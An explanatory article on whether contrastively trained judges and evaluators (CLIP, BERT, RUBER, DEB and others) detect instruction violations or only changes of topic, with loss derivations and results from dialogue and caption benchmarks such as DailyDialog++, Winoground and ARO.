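# Do contrastively trained judges detect violations of instructions or only changes of topic?

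## How a contrastive judge is trained and what random negatives reward

In contrastive training, a developer collects true pairs, such as a question and its answer or an image and its caption, and trains a model to score each true pair higher than mismatched pairs. This requires no labelling, because the true pairs already exist in the data and shuffling them produces the mismatches. These models are used for image search and document search. Developers also use them as judges, taking a high score for an instruction and a response as a sign that the response followed the instruction. That inference is safe only if training made the model sensitive to more than the instruction's subject.

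Take the instruction "Summarise this article on coral reefs in three bullet points, without numbers", and four responses to it:

- three bullet points on coral reefs, with no numbers in them;
- three bullet points on the history of railways;
- a single paragraph on coral reefs, with no numbers in it;
- three bullet points on coral reefs, one of which gives a percentage.

The first response complies. The railway summary is off topic, the paragraph has the wrong format, and the summary with a percentage violates one constraint. A judge that compares only subject matter rejects the railway summary and gives the other three responses about the same score.

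A pair's compatibility score is the number a judge gives it. A random negative is a mismatched pair whose second item comes from an unrelated example, so that item is usually off topic, like the railway summary. A near miss keeps the topic of the request but breaks at least one requirement, as the paragraph and the summary with a percentage do. A hard negative is a near miss that developers use as a mismatched pair in training. A hard positive is a rewording that keeps the meaning, so its score should stay high.

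Two designs are common for contrastive judges. A dual encoder turns the instruction and the response into separate vectors (lists of numbers) and scores the pair by comparing them. CLIP, the model for images and captions that OpenAI released in 2021, works this way. A cross-encoder reads both items together before it gives a score, so it can check each part of the response against each part of the instruction, but it must run again for every pair. The same contrastive loss can train either design, as *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) points out, because the loss needs only one number per pair. Reward models and generative judges need not involve contrastive training on shuffled pairs. A reward model scores outputs to train or select another model, and a generative judge is a language model that answers in words whether an output meets a requirement.

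Researchers often measure a judge by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge scores a random compliant item above a random violating one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends heavily on which violations the test includes. The judge that compares only subject matter gets close to 1 when the violations are railway summaries, and 0.5 when they are near misses.

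### The loss and its ideal score

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. For an instruction $x$, its true response $y_0$ and $N-1$ negatives $y_1, \dots, y_{N-1}$, it is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(s(x,y_0)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \exp(s(x,y_j)/\tau)}\right].$$

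Here $s(x,y)$ is the compatibility score, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true response among the $N$ candidates, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on the true response and $\ln N$ when it assigns equal probability to every candidate.

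The negatives usually come from the training batch. In a batch of $N$ pairs, the responses to the other $N-1$ instructions serve as negatives for each instruction. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that these negatives need no extra memory because the model has to encode those responses anyway. The gradient that Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) derive in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* implies that each negative influences training in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. A near miss would therefore get most of the weight, but only if the batch contains one. *Beyond Binary* (2026) credits this weighting for the results of BBCritic, a contrastively trained critic of the actions that AI agents take in graphical interfaces. Raising the number of negatives from 2 to 16 lifted the success rate slightly, from 65.6% to 66.4%,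 while the rate for a version with separate yes-or-no training fell from 54.4% to 50.8%.

What would a perfect model learn from this loss? Suppose that one of the $N$ candidates came from $p(y|x)$, the distribution of true responses to $x$, and the others from $p(y)$, the distribution of responses in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_i$ is the true one is

$$\frac{p(y_i|x)\prod_{l\neq i}p(y_l)}{\sum_j p(y_j|x)\prod_{l\neq j}p(y_l)} = \frac{p(y_i|x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j|x)/p(y_j)}.$$

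The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these, and they match when

$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ can take any value because it adds the same amount to the score of every candidate for a given instruction, so it cancels in the fraction. The number of negatives does not appear in the formula. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that a ranking loss of this form recovers $p(y|x)$ with any number of negatives, provided the model is flexible enough to represent it. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) interprets the scores of CLIP and its successor SigLIP in the same way.

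So the loss does not forbid a judge to learn constraints. If people who ask for bullet points usually get them, a paragraph is less likely given the instruction than it is in general, and the ideal score falls. Even the ideal score, though, measures what usually follows an instruction, which is not quite the same as what obeys it. Suppose that a fifth of the responses in the data ignore the ban on numbers, and that summaries with and without numbers are equally common overall. The ideal score then separates the two by only $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. The free term $c(x)$ also matters for anyone who sets a threshold, since a score that ranks responses to one instruction correctly need not mean the same thing for another instruction. (CLIP's loss ranks captions for each image and images for each caption, which at the optimum reduces the free term to a single constant.)

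Energy-based models use the same kind of score with the sign reversed, so low energy means that an input and a candidate are highly compatible. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built text and image models that start from a random prediction and adjust it step by step to lower the energy. They call the energy function a verifier. It defines an unnormalised probability, $p(x,y) \propto e^{-E(x,y)}$, so a low-energy response has high probability under the model for that input. The function can verify a constraint only to the extent that training has raised the energy of responses that break it.

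### What a batch of random negatives rewards

The incentive can be weak. Suppose, for example, that instructions cover 1,000 equally likely topics and ask for one of two equally likely formats, that every true response gets both right, and that each batch holds 256 pairs.

Guessing costs $\ln 256 = 5.55$ nats. Now take a judge that detects the topic perfectly and ignores the format. Each instruction faces 255 negatives, and each of these has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sharing its topic. If $K$ negatives do, the judge divides its probability equally among $1+K$ candidates and loses $\ln(1+K)$. There are no such negatives 77.5% of the time, one 19.8% of the time and two 2.5% of the time, so the average loss is

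$$0.198\ln 2 + 0.025\ln 3 + 0.002\ln 4 + \dots \approx 0.168.$$

A judge that also detects the format confuses the true response only with negatives that share both its topic and its format. Each negative has a 1-in-2,000 chance of sharing both, and the average loss is 0.086. The loss cannot reach zero because it treats these negatives as wrong even though they are good responses.

Of the 5.46 nats that the better judge saves over guessing, the topic accounts for 5.38 and the format for 0.08, or 1.5%.

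Adding one near miss for each instruction, on the right topic but in the wrong format, forces the topic-only judge to divide its probability between at least two candidates every time and raises its average loss, $\mathbb{E}\ln(2+K)$, to 0.79. The other judge rejects the near miss, so its loss stays at 0.086. The reward for attending to format therefore grows from 0.08 to 0.71 nats, more than eightfold. In practice, developers may let every instruction in the batch compete with every added near miss, as Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) did when they retrained CLIP in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*. Both losses are then higher, because a near miss for one instruction can be a correct response to another on the same topic, but the gap between them is still large, at exactly $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

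| Average loss in nats | Random negatives only | One near miss per instruction | Near misses shared across the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.55 | 5.55 | 6.24 |
| Topic only | 0.168 | 0.793 | 0.861 |
| Topic and format | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.168 |

The figures depend on the ratio of topics to batch size. With a million topics and the same batch size, the reward for format under random negatives drops below 0.0001 nats. With 1,000 topics and a batch of 32,768, it rises to about 0.68 nats, because random draws supply plenty of near misses. Large batches are therefore a partial remedy that works best in narrow domains, where many examples share a topic.

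Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proved a general result of this kind for captions. Binding means getting right which property or role belongs to which thing, beyond registering that both are present. A model with binding can tell a red car beside a blue dog from the same scene with the two colours exchanged. Lo considers training with one negative per example. Let $\pi$ be the share of negatives that deliberately swap two properties, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ the share of random negatives that happen to contain the same objects and properties as the true caption. Replacing any scorer with a version that ignores all pairings raises the loss by at most

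$$(\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2,$$

plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the other mismatches become easier to reject. The proof is short. Pairings matter only when the negative has the same ingredients as the true caption. In those cases the blind scorer is reduced to a coin toss, which costs $\log 2$, and no scorer can do better than zero.

Ordinary in-batch training has $\pi = 0$. In the example of topics and formats, one random negative shares the topic with probability 1/1,000, so the bound is 0.0007 nats. Lo also shows that getting every pairing backwards raises a scorer's loss by only $\pi$ times the average score gap between the right caption and the swapped one, up to similarly small terms. A judge that systematically prefers the wrong caption can therefore have almost as low a training loss as one that prefers the right caption. The bound covers any architecture, but Lo leaves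 open the case of many negatives at once. The batch of 256 above is such a case, and its reward is larger than 0.0007 nats because each instruction has 255 chances of being paired with a near miss.

### Shortcut features

A small reward could still be enough if training ran for long enough, depending on what the model learns first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a shortcut feature as one that is easy to learn and gives seemingly good results on standard tests, and topic fits that description well.

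Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, directly tested how image features compete during contrastive training. They used SimCLR, which trains an image model to match two altered copies of the same picture. In one experiment, each picture contained two handwritten digits, one kept at a fixed size and the other enlarged. When both digits were small, a simple classifier using the learned features recognised the fixed digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was four times as wide and as tall, accuracy on the fixed digit fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. A network trained with ordinary labels still reached 99.0%, which shows that the small digit was still legible.

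In another experiment they attached a few random bits to each image, identical in both copies, and this was enough to stop the model learning about the image itself. To offset each additional bit, the batch had to grow by a constant factor, so the required size soon exceeded that of the whole dataset. In the coral-reef example, likewise, a thousand topics amount to about ten bits, and each further bit of topic detail halves the number of negatives that share the topic. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports the same effect with a watermark shared by both copies. Once SimCLR had learned to match the watermark, its loss dropped quickly to zero, which left little training signal for learning what the picture showed.

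Robinson and colleagues prove that, with independent, evenly distributed features and infinitely many negatives, some encoders that suppress a given feature reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, as do some that keep it. The ideal score derived above uses every feature because the derivation allows any function of the pair. Robinson and colleagues instead compare two vectors of length one, and a single feature spread evenly over the sphere of such vectors is enough to reach the minimum. They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture, so a falling training loss is poor evidence that a judge is learning to detect finer requirements.

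Their second theorem shows a risk in using harder negatives, the obvious remedy. If the true pair and all its negatives share a feature, every optimal encoder suppresses that feature. In the experiments, harder negatives improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. A judge trained only on near misses could similarly become worse at detecting changes of topic, which is a reason to mix near misses with random negatives.

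The most direct recent evidence comes from audio models. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) trained a contrastive model of audio and text on a large amount of additional spoken-word data. Its accuracy at spotting keywords rose from 13% to 89%, but its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 35% to 21%. Tonmoy then tried to restore the lost ability with 29,428 clips whose captions all mentioned emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter, but emotion accuracy did not change. A set of only 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in different moods raised it to 51% after the same number of passes through the data. If a caption mentions a yelling man and some ducks, the model can match it to its clip by the sound of the ducks and ignore the yelling. When all the actors speak the same sentences, the model can't rely on the words to match captions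 to clips.

Tonmoy tested this explanation on the larger set without changing the audio. Filling each batch with clips of similar scenes gave 22% accuracy, against 23% with random batches. Replacing the captions with 16 stock phrases that named only the tone of voice raised accuracy from 22% to 31%, averaged over three runs, but lowered performance on keywords by about three points. On recordings of less scripted speech, the gain was only two points. Tonmoy acknowledges that the relabelling also gave the model a cleaner emotion label, so the test does not fully isolate the choice of negatives. The failure of the similar-scene batches is the more useful result for anyone who builds hard negatives. Those negatives were closer to the true caption but still differed from it in incidental details, which the model could keep using. This suggests that training a judge of instructions on many phrases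 like "without numbers" will do little unless some of the negatives differ from the true response in exactly that respect.

### Negatives, single vectors and tests

A judge may overlook a near miss because of its architecture as well as its random negatives. A dual encoder must fit everything about a response into one vector before making any comparison. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) blame both causes in *No Hard Negatives Required*. They argue that long captions let a model find the right image from a loose collection of words, and that the final pooling step, which merges the parts of an image or caption into one vector, destroys the link between adjectives and nouns. If pooling is the main cause, better negatives will bring only limited improvement.

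Lo's results suggest that today's dual encoders have room to improve before they reach a hard limit. Given enough dimensions, some arrangement of vectors can always satisfy the requirements of binding, so failure is not mathematically inevitable. Lo measured how far apart 18 text encoders place a caption and its swapped version, and found distances of 25% to 35% of the maximum possible when both stay close to a neutral list of the same words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) likewise finds the failure in the comparison between image and text, not within either alone. Nested structure may be harder. Lo shows that, for one classical way of building vectors out of parts, the score gap between a correct structure and a minimally altered one shrinks by a constant factor with each level of nesting. At 512 dimensions, the size of CLIP's smaller models,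 about two levels remain distinguishable. An instruction with an exception inside a condition is already at that depth, though the result does not cover encoders that build their vectors differently.

Benchmarks can also fail to show whether a judge detects more than the topic. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of captions in two standard image-search benchmarks and found that most models lost little accuracy. The wrong answers in such a benchmark, like random negatives in training, are mostly about something else, so a judge that detects only the topic passes. Some caption benchmarks are too easy for a different reason. Their wrong answers are scrambled, ungrammatical sentences, which a model can reject without looking at the image.

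Comparing judges helps to tell these explanations apart. If a cross-encoder trained only on random negatives also fails to detect near misses, the single vector cannot be the whole problem. If a dual encoder still fails to detect them after training on well-matched near misses, random negatives cannot be the whole problem. If a model picks the right response without seeing the instruction, the test is measuring something other than compliance.

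## Dialogue evaluators trained on random replies

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, helps separate these explanations. It is a cross-encoder trained partly on random negatives, in a task that Devlin, Chang and colleagues called next-sentence prediction in *BERT* (2018). The model reads two passages and decides whether the second follows the first in the original text. In half of the training pairs it does, and in the other half the second passage comes from a random place in the corpus. BERT gives each pair a yes-or-no answer instead of ranking candidates, but the training incentive is much the same. The finished model answered correctly 97% to 98% of the time.

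A year later, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued in *ALBERT* that this task mixes topic with coherence. A passage from another document both changes the topic and breaks coherence, and the change of topic is easier to learn to detect. They proposed sentence-order prediction instead, in which both passages come from the same document and the negative is the same pair in reverse. For example, "Beat the eggs" followed by "Pour them into the pan" would be a true pair, and the reverse order would be its negative. Both versions contain the same words, so a model cannot tell them apart by topic.

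Lan and colleagues then took the models trained on each task and tested them on the other. The models were small versions of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that is also a cross-encoder. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on either test.

| Training task | Accuracy on next-sentence test | Accuracy on sentence-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% |
| Sentence-order prediction | 78.9% | 86.5% |

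A model trained on next-sentence prediction was right nine times out of ten about random passages, but no better than chance at judging whether two passages were in the right order. This failure cannot come from compressing each passage into a single vector, as a dual encoder does, because the model read both passages together. Lan and colleagues conclude that next-sentence prediction teaches a model to detect only changes of topic. Their test supports the slightly narrower claim that it does not teach order, since the model could have learned some other aspect of coherence.

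Training on sentence order transferred better. The model scored 78.9% on random passages without training on any for this task, though that is 11.6 points below the model trained on them. The shortfall is consistent with the theorem of Robinson and colleagues, since topic doesn't help in training when every negative has the same topic as the positive. A developer can also train a model on both errors at once. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Long Document Topic Segmentation Models With Enhanced Coherence Modeling* for a model that finds topic boundaries, using separate labels for a change of topic and for a wrong order within one topic.

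### Scoring replies without a reference answer

Chatbot researchers adopted random negatives before BERT. Older automatic measures compared a chatbot's reply with a reference reply written by a person, often by counting shared words. This works badly in open conversation because two reasonable replies can have almost nothing in common. If someone says "I like dancing and swimming, what about you?", the other person could answer that they paint or that they have no time for hobbies.

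Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, therefore trained a scorer that needs only the previous message $q$ and the reply $r$. One recurrent network turned each of them into a vector, and a small second network computed a compatibility score $s(q,r)$ from the two vectors. For each true pair they drew another reply $r^-$ at random from the training data and minimised

$$J = \max\{0,\ \Delta - s(q,r) + s(q,r^-)\}.$$

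Once the true reply outscores the random one by the margin $\Delta$, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. If topic alone produces a gap of that size, training on the pair does not require the scorer to learn anything else.

RUBER nevertheless did well on the standard test of the time, correlation with human ratings. Tao and colleagues trained it on 1.4 million exchanges from the Chinese forum Douban and asked nine volunteers to rate replies from two chatbots. The scorer's correlation with the ratings was 0.43 for one chatbot and 0.41 for the other. Averaging its score with a measure of similarity to a reference reply raised these figures to 0.46 and 0.45. The volunteers' average correlation with one another was 0.49 and 0.47. But correlation with human ratings, like AUROC, depends on which errors the test includes, and a judge that detects only changes of topic does well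 if most of the chatbots' bad replies are off topic.

### Adversarial replies in DailyDialog++

Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) built a harder test, the DailyDialog++ dataset, in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. It has 19,071 conversations with five relevant replies each. For 11,429 of the conversations, annotators also wrote five adversarial replies, which had to use words from the conversation, or closely related ones, and still be unacceptable. Two other annotators checked every adversarial reply and removed or rewrote any that might pass as an answer.

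In one conversation, a speaker boasts of being able to do 30 push-ups a minute and the other doubts it. "Start your timer, here we go" is a relevant reply. The adversarial replies include "Push up the window and look out for a minute" and one asking whether the other person wants 40 squats. Only the squats reply is fully a near miss, because it stays on the subject of exercise. The window reply shares words with the conversation but not its topic. The dataset contains both kinds, so it mainly tests whether an evaluator can recognize an irrelevant reply despite shared vocabulary.

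Sai and colleagues also built a new evaluator, DEB, by further training BERT on Reddit conversations, using 654 million true pairs of context and reply and as many random ones. They then trained DEB and several older evaluators on DailyDialog++ with different sets of negatives. The table gives each evaluator's accuracy at separating relevant replies from random ones, then from adversarial ones. BERT+DNN is a small network that takes BERT's word vectors as input, and RUBER-Large is a bigger version of RUBER's reference-free scorer.

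| Evaluator | Trained on random negatives | Trained on adversarial negatives | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.7% / 60.1% | 60.5% / 87.7% | 73.9% / 86.6% |
| RUBER | 78.2% / 65.0% | 70.8% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 83.9% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4% / 68.9% | 64.0% / 90.5% | 79.9% / 86.5% |
| DEB | 88.3% / 66.8% | 86.2% / 82.0% | 88.7% / 92.7% |

These accuracies average over relevant and irrelevant replies, so they understate the failure. After training on random negatives, DEB accepted 87.9% of relevant replies and rejected about 89% of random replies, but it rejected only 45.6% of adversarial ones.

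Training on many more random negatives barely improved performance against adversarial replies. The original BERT, with no training on dialogue, scored 72.7% against random replies and 58.1% against adversarial ones. Training on Reddit raised these scores by 11.5 and 1.7 points, respectively. But adding just 500 adversarial replies, covering 100 conversations, to the DailyDialog++ training set raised the share of adversarial replies that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%. The architecture stayed the same, so the choice of negatives accounts for most of the failure to reject adversarial replies.

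Training only on adversarial replies made evaluators worse on random ones, as Robinson and colleagues' theorem would suggest. RUBER-Large became very good at rejecting adversarial replies but lost 18 points on random ones. DEB lost only two points, perhaps because it had already been trained on hundreds of millions of random pairs. Training on both kinds gave the best overall result for nearly every evaluator.

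Sai and colleagues also deliberately damaged relevant replies. When they reversed the word order, DEB still accepted 60.0% of the replies and RUBER-Large accepted 70.3%. When they kept only the nouns, DEB accepted 60.1%. These evaluators evidently relied a good deal on which words a reply contained, as CLIP did when Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled its captions. DEB's scores still correlated with human ratings of chatbot replies better than those of any other evaluator in the study, at 0.44, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would have missed the problem.

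### Making the negatives automatically

Human-written negatives are expensive, so Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, generated negative replies with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, instead. They first sorted the errors in replies that resemble the conversation into seven types, several of which are similar to violations of instructions. A reply can get the time wrong, as when someone asks about plans for Monday and is told what the other person did yesterday. It can also be something the other speaker would say, as when a job applicant who is asked about salary expectations offers to pay for overtime.

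Their mask-and-fill method alters an existing sentence, which can be the true reply, a line of the conversation or a similar reply from elsewhere in the data. It blanks out at least two parts of the sentence. A version of GPT-2 trained to fill blanks to suit a conversation then fills them, but it is given a random conversation instead of the real one. For example, a hotel guest's reply about having enjoyed the stay becomes one about having enjoyed "the marriage". Because the new words might still make a good reply, the method bans the original words, makes closely related words 100 times less likely and discards results that differ too little from the original. It also generates up to four versions of each sentence and uses another language model to select the more fluent ones.

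Keyword-guided generation writes a new sentence as the negative example. GPT-2 first learns to produce a reply from a conversation and some keywords. The method then gives it one to three keywords from the real conversation, along with a random conversation. For the question "How long did it take you to get your license?", GPT-2 receives the keyword "license" and a conversation about visiting a park, and it produces "We will bring our license and documents." A variant sometimes replaces a keyword with a related word, such as "holidays" for "christmas".

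Gupta and colleagues trained BERT on equal numbers of random negatives and negatives from one other source, then tested it on DailyDialog++. They also measured how well its scores correlated with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of replies from chatbots.

| Source of the added negatives | Accuracy, adversarial test | Accuracy, random test | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random replies | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.30 |
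| Rule-based word edits | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.32 |
| Search for replies with similar words | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.31 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.34 |
| Keyword-guided, with related words | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.38 |
| Human-written adversarial replies | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.35 |

Both methods achieved about 70% of the gain from human-written negatives, with little or no loss in performance on random replies. The search engine did surprisingly well for a simple method, though it can only return replies already in the data.

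GPT-3, a larger language model, narrowed the gap further. In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) showed it two conversations with human-written adversarial replies, then a new conversation, and asked for five irrelevant replies containing the new conversation's keywords. In one conversation, an employer turns an applicant down for not being resourceful enough. One of GPT-3's replies tells the listener they are so resourceful that they could work with people anywhere in the world. When Lee and colleagues changed "irrelevant" to "negative" in the request, GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative replies instead.

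The test asked a model to pick the relevant reply from a list that also held five adversarial ones. BERT was right 67.4% of the time after training with random negatives alone, 85.6% with mask-and-fill, 93.7% with GPT-3's replies and 95.4% with human-written ones. GPT-3 cost about three cents per conversation, roughly a tenth of the price of human annotators. Human checkers judged 4.2% of GPT-3's negatives to be valid answers, against 2.4% for mask-and-fill and 1.4% for human-written ones. This is not obviously worse than random sampling, since Sai and colleagues' annotators confirmed only 95% of their random negatives as irrelevant.

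The checkers also judged 47% of the human-written adversarial replies to be no harder than random ones, so a high score on DailyDialog++ partly reflects easy cases. All these methods change the reply and keep the conversation fixed, whereas some later training sets for reward models change the instruction.

### Transfer to other kinds of bad reply

The gains from mask-and-fill and keyword-guided generation show that training on machine-made adversarial replies can help with human-written ones. But the two kinds of reply are closely related. Gupta and colleagues designed their negatives to resemble the conversation without answering it, and Sai and colleagues had asked their annotators to write the same kind of reply. Lee and colleagues' main result is weaker evidence of transfer, because the examples given to GPT-3 came from the same dataset as the test. Nine example conversations were enough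 for nearly the full gain.

PersonaChat, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, is a more distant test. Its adversarial reply is a line copied from earlier in the same conversation. Lee and colleagues had GPT-3 write negatives for PersonaChat using examples from DailyDialog++. The model's share of correct choices rose from 31.6% to 68.4% on the adversarial test but fell from 81.5% to 77.4% on random replies. The ability to avoid replies that merely resemble the conversation seems to carry over, although the model still chose wrongly almost a third of the time on the adversarial test.

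Rule-based edits negate sentences and swap names, pronouns or numbers, so they resemble a violation of a single constraint more than any other negatives in Gupta and colleagues' study. Training on them did not improve accuracy on human-written adversarial replies, but it did improve agreement with human ratings of chatbots. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because real chatbots contradict themselves and get facts wrong more often than the replies in the adversarial test do. The same reasoning may explain why training on keyword-guided negatives led to better agreement with the ratings than training on human-written ones, but lower accuracy on the test.

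Training helped most when the bad replies in the test involved the same shortcut as the negative examples used in training. These experiments do not show that an evaluator trained not to rely on shared words would detect a wrong format or a forbidden number, because the conversations contain no such instructions. Later tests separated the types of error. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), for example, includes separate sets of random replies, replies with swapped names and replies that contradict the conversation.

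### Language models as evaluators

Generative judges now do much of this work. *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) compared evaluators on adversarial replies and found that existing methods based on large language models agreed best with human ratings. DEB and an evaluator trained on mask-and-fill negatives agreed less well, and USR, an older evaluator trained on random replies, agreed only weakly.

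The errors also shifted toward rejecting good replies. In *SLIDE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked language models to classify replies from DailyDialog++. GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the adversarial replies but accepted only 80.4% of the relevant ones, and the older GPT-3.5 accepted 59.4%. In one conversation, a speaker explains when the Dragon Boat Festival takes place and the other replies, "I did not hear about that." People gave this reply 4.7 out of 5, while two evaluators based on GPT-4 gave it 2.25 and 2.75. The trained evaluators in Gupta and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, giving a low score to a reply that answered a concert invitation by mentioning that rain was likely.

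For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model contrastively on the dataset's adversarial replies. It accepted 91.8% of relevant replies and rejected 90.3% of adversarial ones. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-4's (91.1% against 88.9%), but it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. The language models compared are also several generations old now, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models.

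Contrastive evaluators are still used, partly as components of larger systems. SLIDE combines a small contrastive model's score with a large language model's. On DailyDialog++, the combined score had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 alone and 0.73 for the small model alone. GPT-4 did better by itself on two other datasets, but it had also written the replies in them. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts a small model's scores into the language model's prompt, then uses them again to adjust the language model's rating.

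## Testing CLIP on captions and images that differ in one detail

The adversarial replies in those dialogue tests were often wrong in several ways at once, so a correct rejection did not show which fault had caused it. Captions let a researcher test one fault at a time, by changing a single detail in a true caption and checking whether the model's score falls.

Most of these tests involve CLIP, the dual encoder for images and captions. Its compatibility score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the caption's, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, with random negatives from the same batch. It can search a photo library from a typed description, or recognise a dog by comparing a picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIPScore, a common measure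 of how well an image fits a text, rescales the same cosine.

### Winoground

For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, and found a photograph for each caption. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A judge that ignores word order cannot distinguish the two.

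Call the captions $c_0$ and $c_1$ and their images $i_0$ and $i_1$. A model passes the text test if it picks the right caption for both images:

$$s(c_0,i_0) > s(c_1,i_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s(c_1,i_1) > s(c_0,i_1).$$

It passes the image test if it picks the right image for both captions:

$$s(c_0,i_0) > s(c_0,i_1) \quad\text{and}\quad s(c_1,i_1) > s(c_1,i_0).$$

A model passes the group test if it passes both the text test and the image test. A model that assigned four independent random scores would pass the text test and the image test a quarter of the time each. It would pass the group test one time in six, because the two correct caption-image pairs must get the two highest scores, and there are six equally likely possibilities for which two of the four pairs score highest.

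| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

Crowdworkers saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. The score was the share who said yes, out of at least ten. They did the same task as a judge and could not compare the two captions side by side.

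VinVL had the best group score of the 17 model versions in the study, but it also scored below 16.7%. VinVL is a cross-encoder, so, as with BERT, separate vectors cannot be the cause of its low score. However, it was trained on about 1.9 million images, a tiny fraction of CLIP's data, and might have done better with more.

CLIP did best on 26 examples in which the reordering changes what kind of word something is, such as "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire". Its text score was 81%, slightly above the crowdworkers' 77%. A fire truck and a burning truck are almost different topics, so these examples require the least binding.

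Winoground is small, and some of its examples require more than matching words to things. All ten crowdworkers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its photographs because the child has a magnifying glass in each, although only one shows the child looking through it. Failing an example like this is weak evidence that a model can't match properties to objects.

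### ARO and the shuffled captions

The ARO benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is narrower and more than a hundred times as large. They took photographs that people had already annotated with objects, properties and relations, cropped each to the two relevant objects, and wrote a true and a false caption for it. In 23,937 cases the false caption reverses a relation, so "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". In 28,748 cases it swaps two properties, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". The model chooses between the two captions for each image, so guessing gives 50%.

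CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time for properties, 61% for verbs and 56% for spatial relations. BLIP, a model from 2022, reached 88% on properties but only 56% on verbs, and it gave the caption about grass eating a horse a probability of 81%. In another part of the benchmark, the model had to pick the original caption from a list that included four scrambled versions. Guessing would score 20%, and CLIP scored 46% and 59% on captions from two collections. CLIP therefore favors normal word order to some extent, but it often picked a scrambled caption.

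These faults had gone unnoticed because researchers usually tested such models on image search, where word order hardly matters, as the experiment with shuffled captions showed. In the standard tests, a model has to match captions with 1,000 or 5,000 photographs. Besides shuffling whole captions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, so that "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" became "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". They also cut the photographs into four strips or nine tiles and rearranged the pieces, which can move an object from below another to above it. Most models lost only a little accuracy in these versions too.

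Picking one photograph out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits of information, and the words "horse", "eating" and "grass" can supply most of that in any order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a model can also ignore word order in training, because CLIP is trained to find matches within random batches. Their experiment altered only the test data, so it supports this claim indirectly, but the claim agrees with the earlier calculation for random negatives.

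### SugarCrepe's more plausible captions

ARO is also flawed, because a model can choose the right caption without using the image when the false one is implausible, such as one in which grass eats a horse. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters with two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. Each chooses the caption it scores higher. Text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks taken from ARO and two similar benchmarks. The false captions in those benchmarks include "Empty zebras", "Sheep is hardwood" and "Books the looking at people are".

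CLIP scored close to chance on ARO even though a model could have passed much of the test from general knowledge, so this flaw in the test does not explain CLIP's poor results. The flaw matters more for high scores, because a model that does well on ARO may have learned only to avoid odd sentences.

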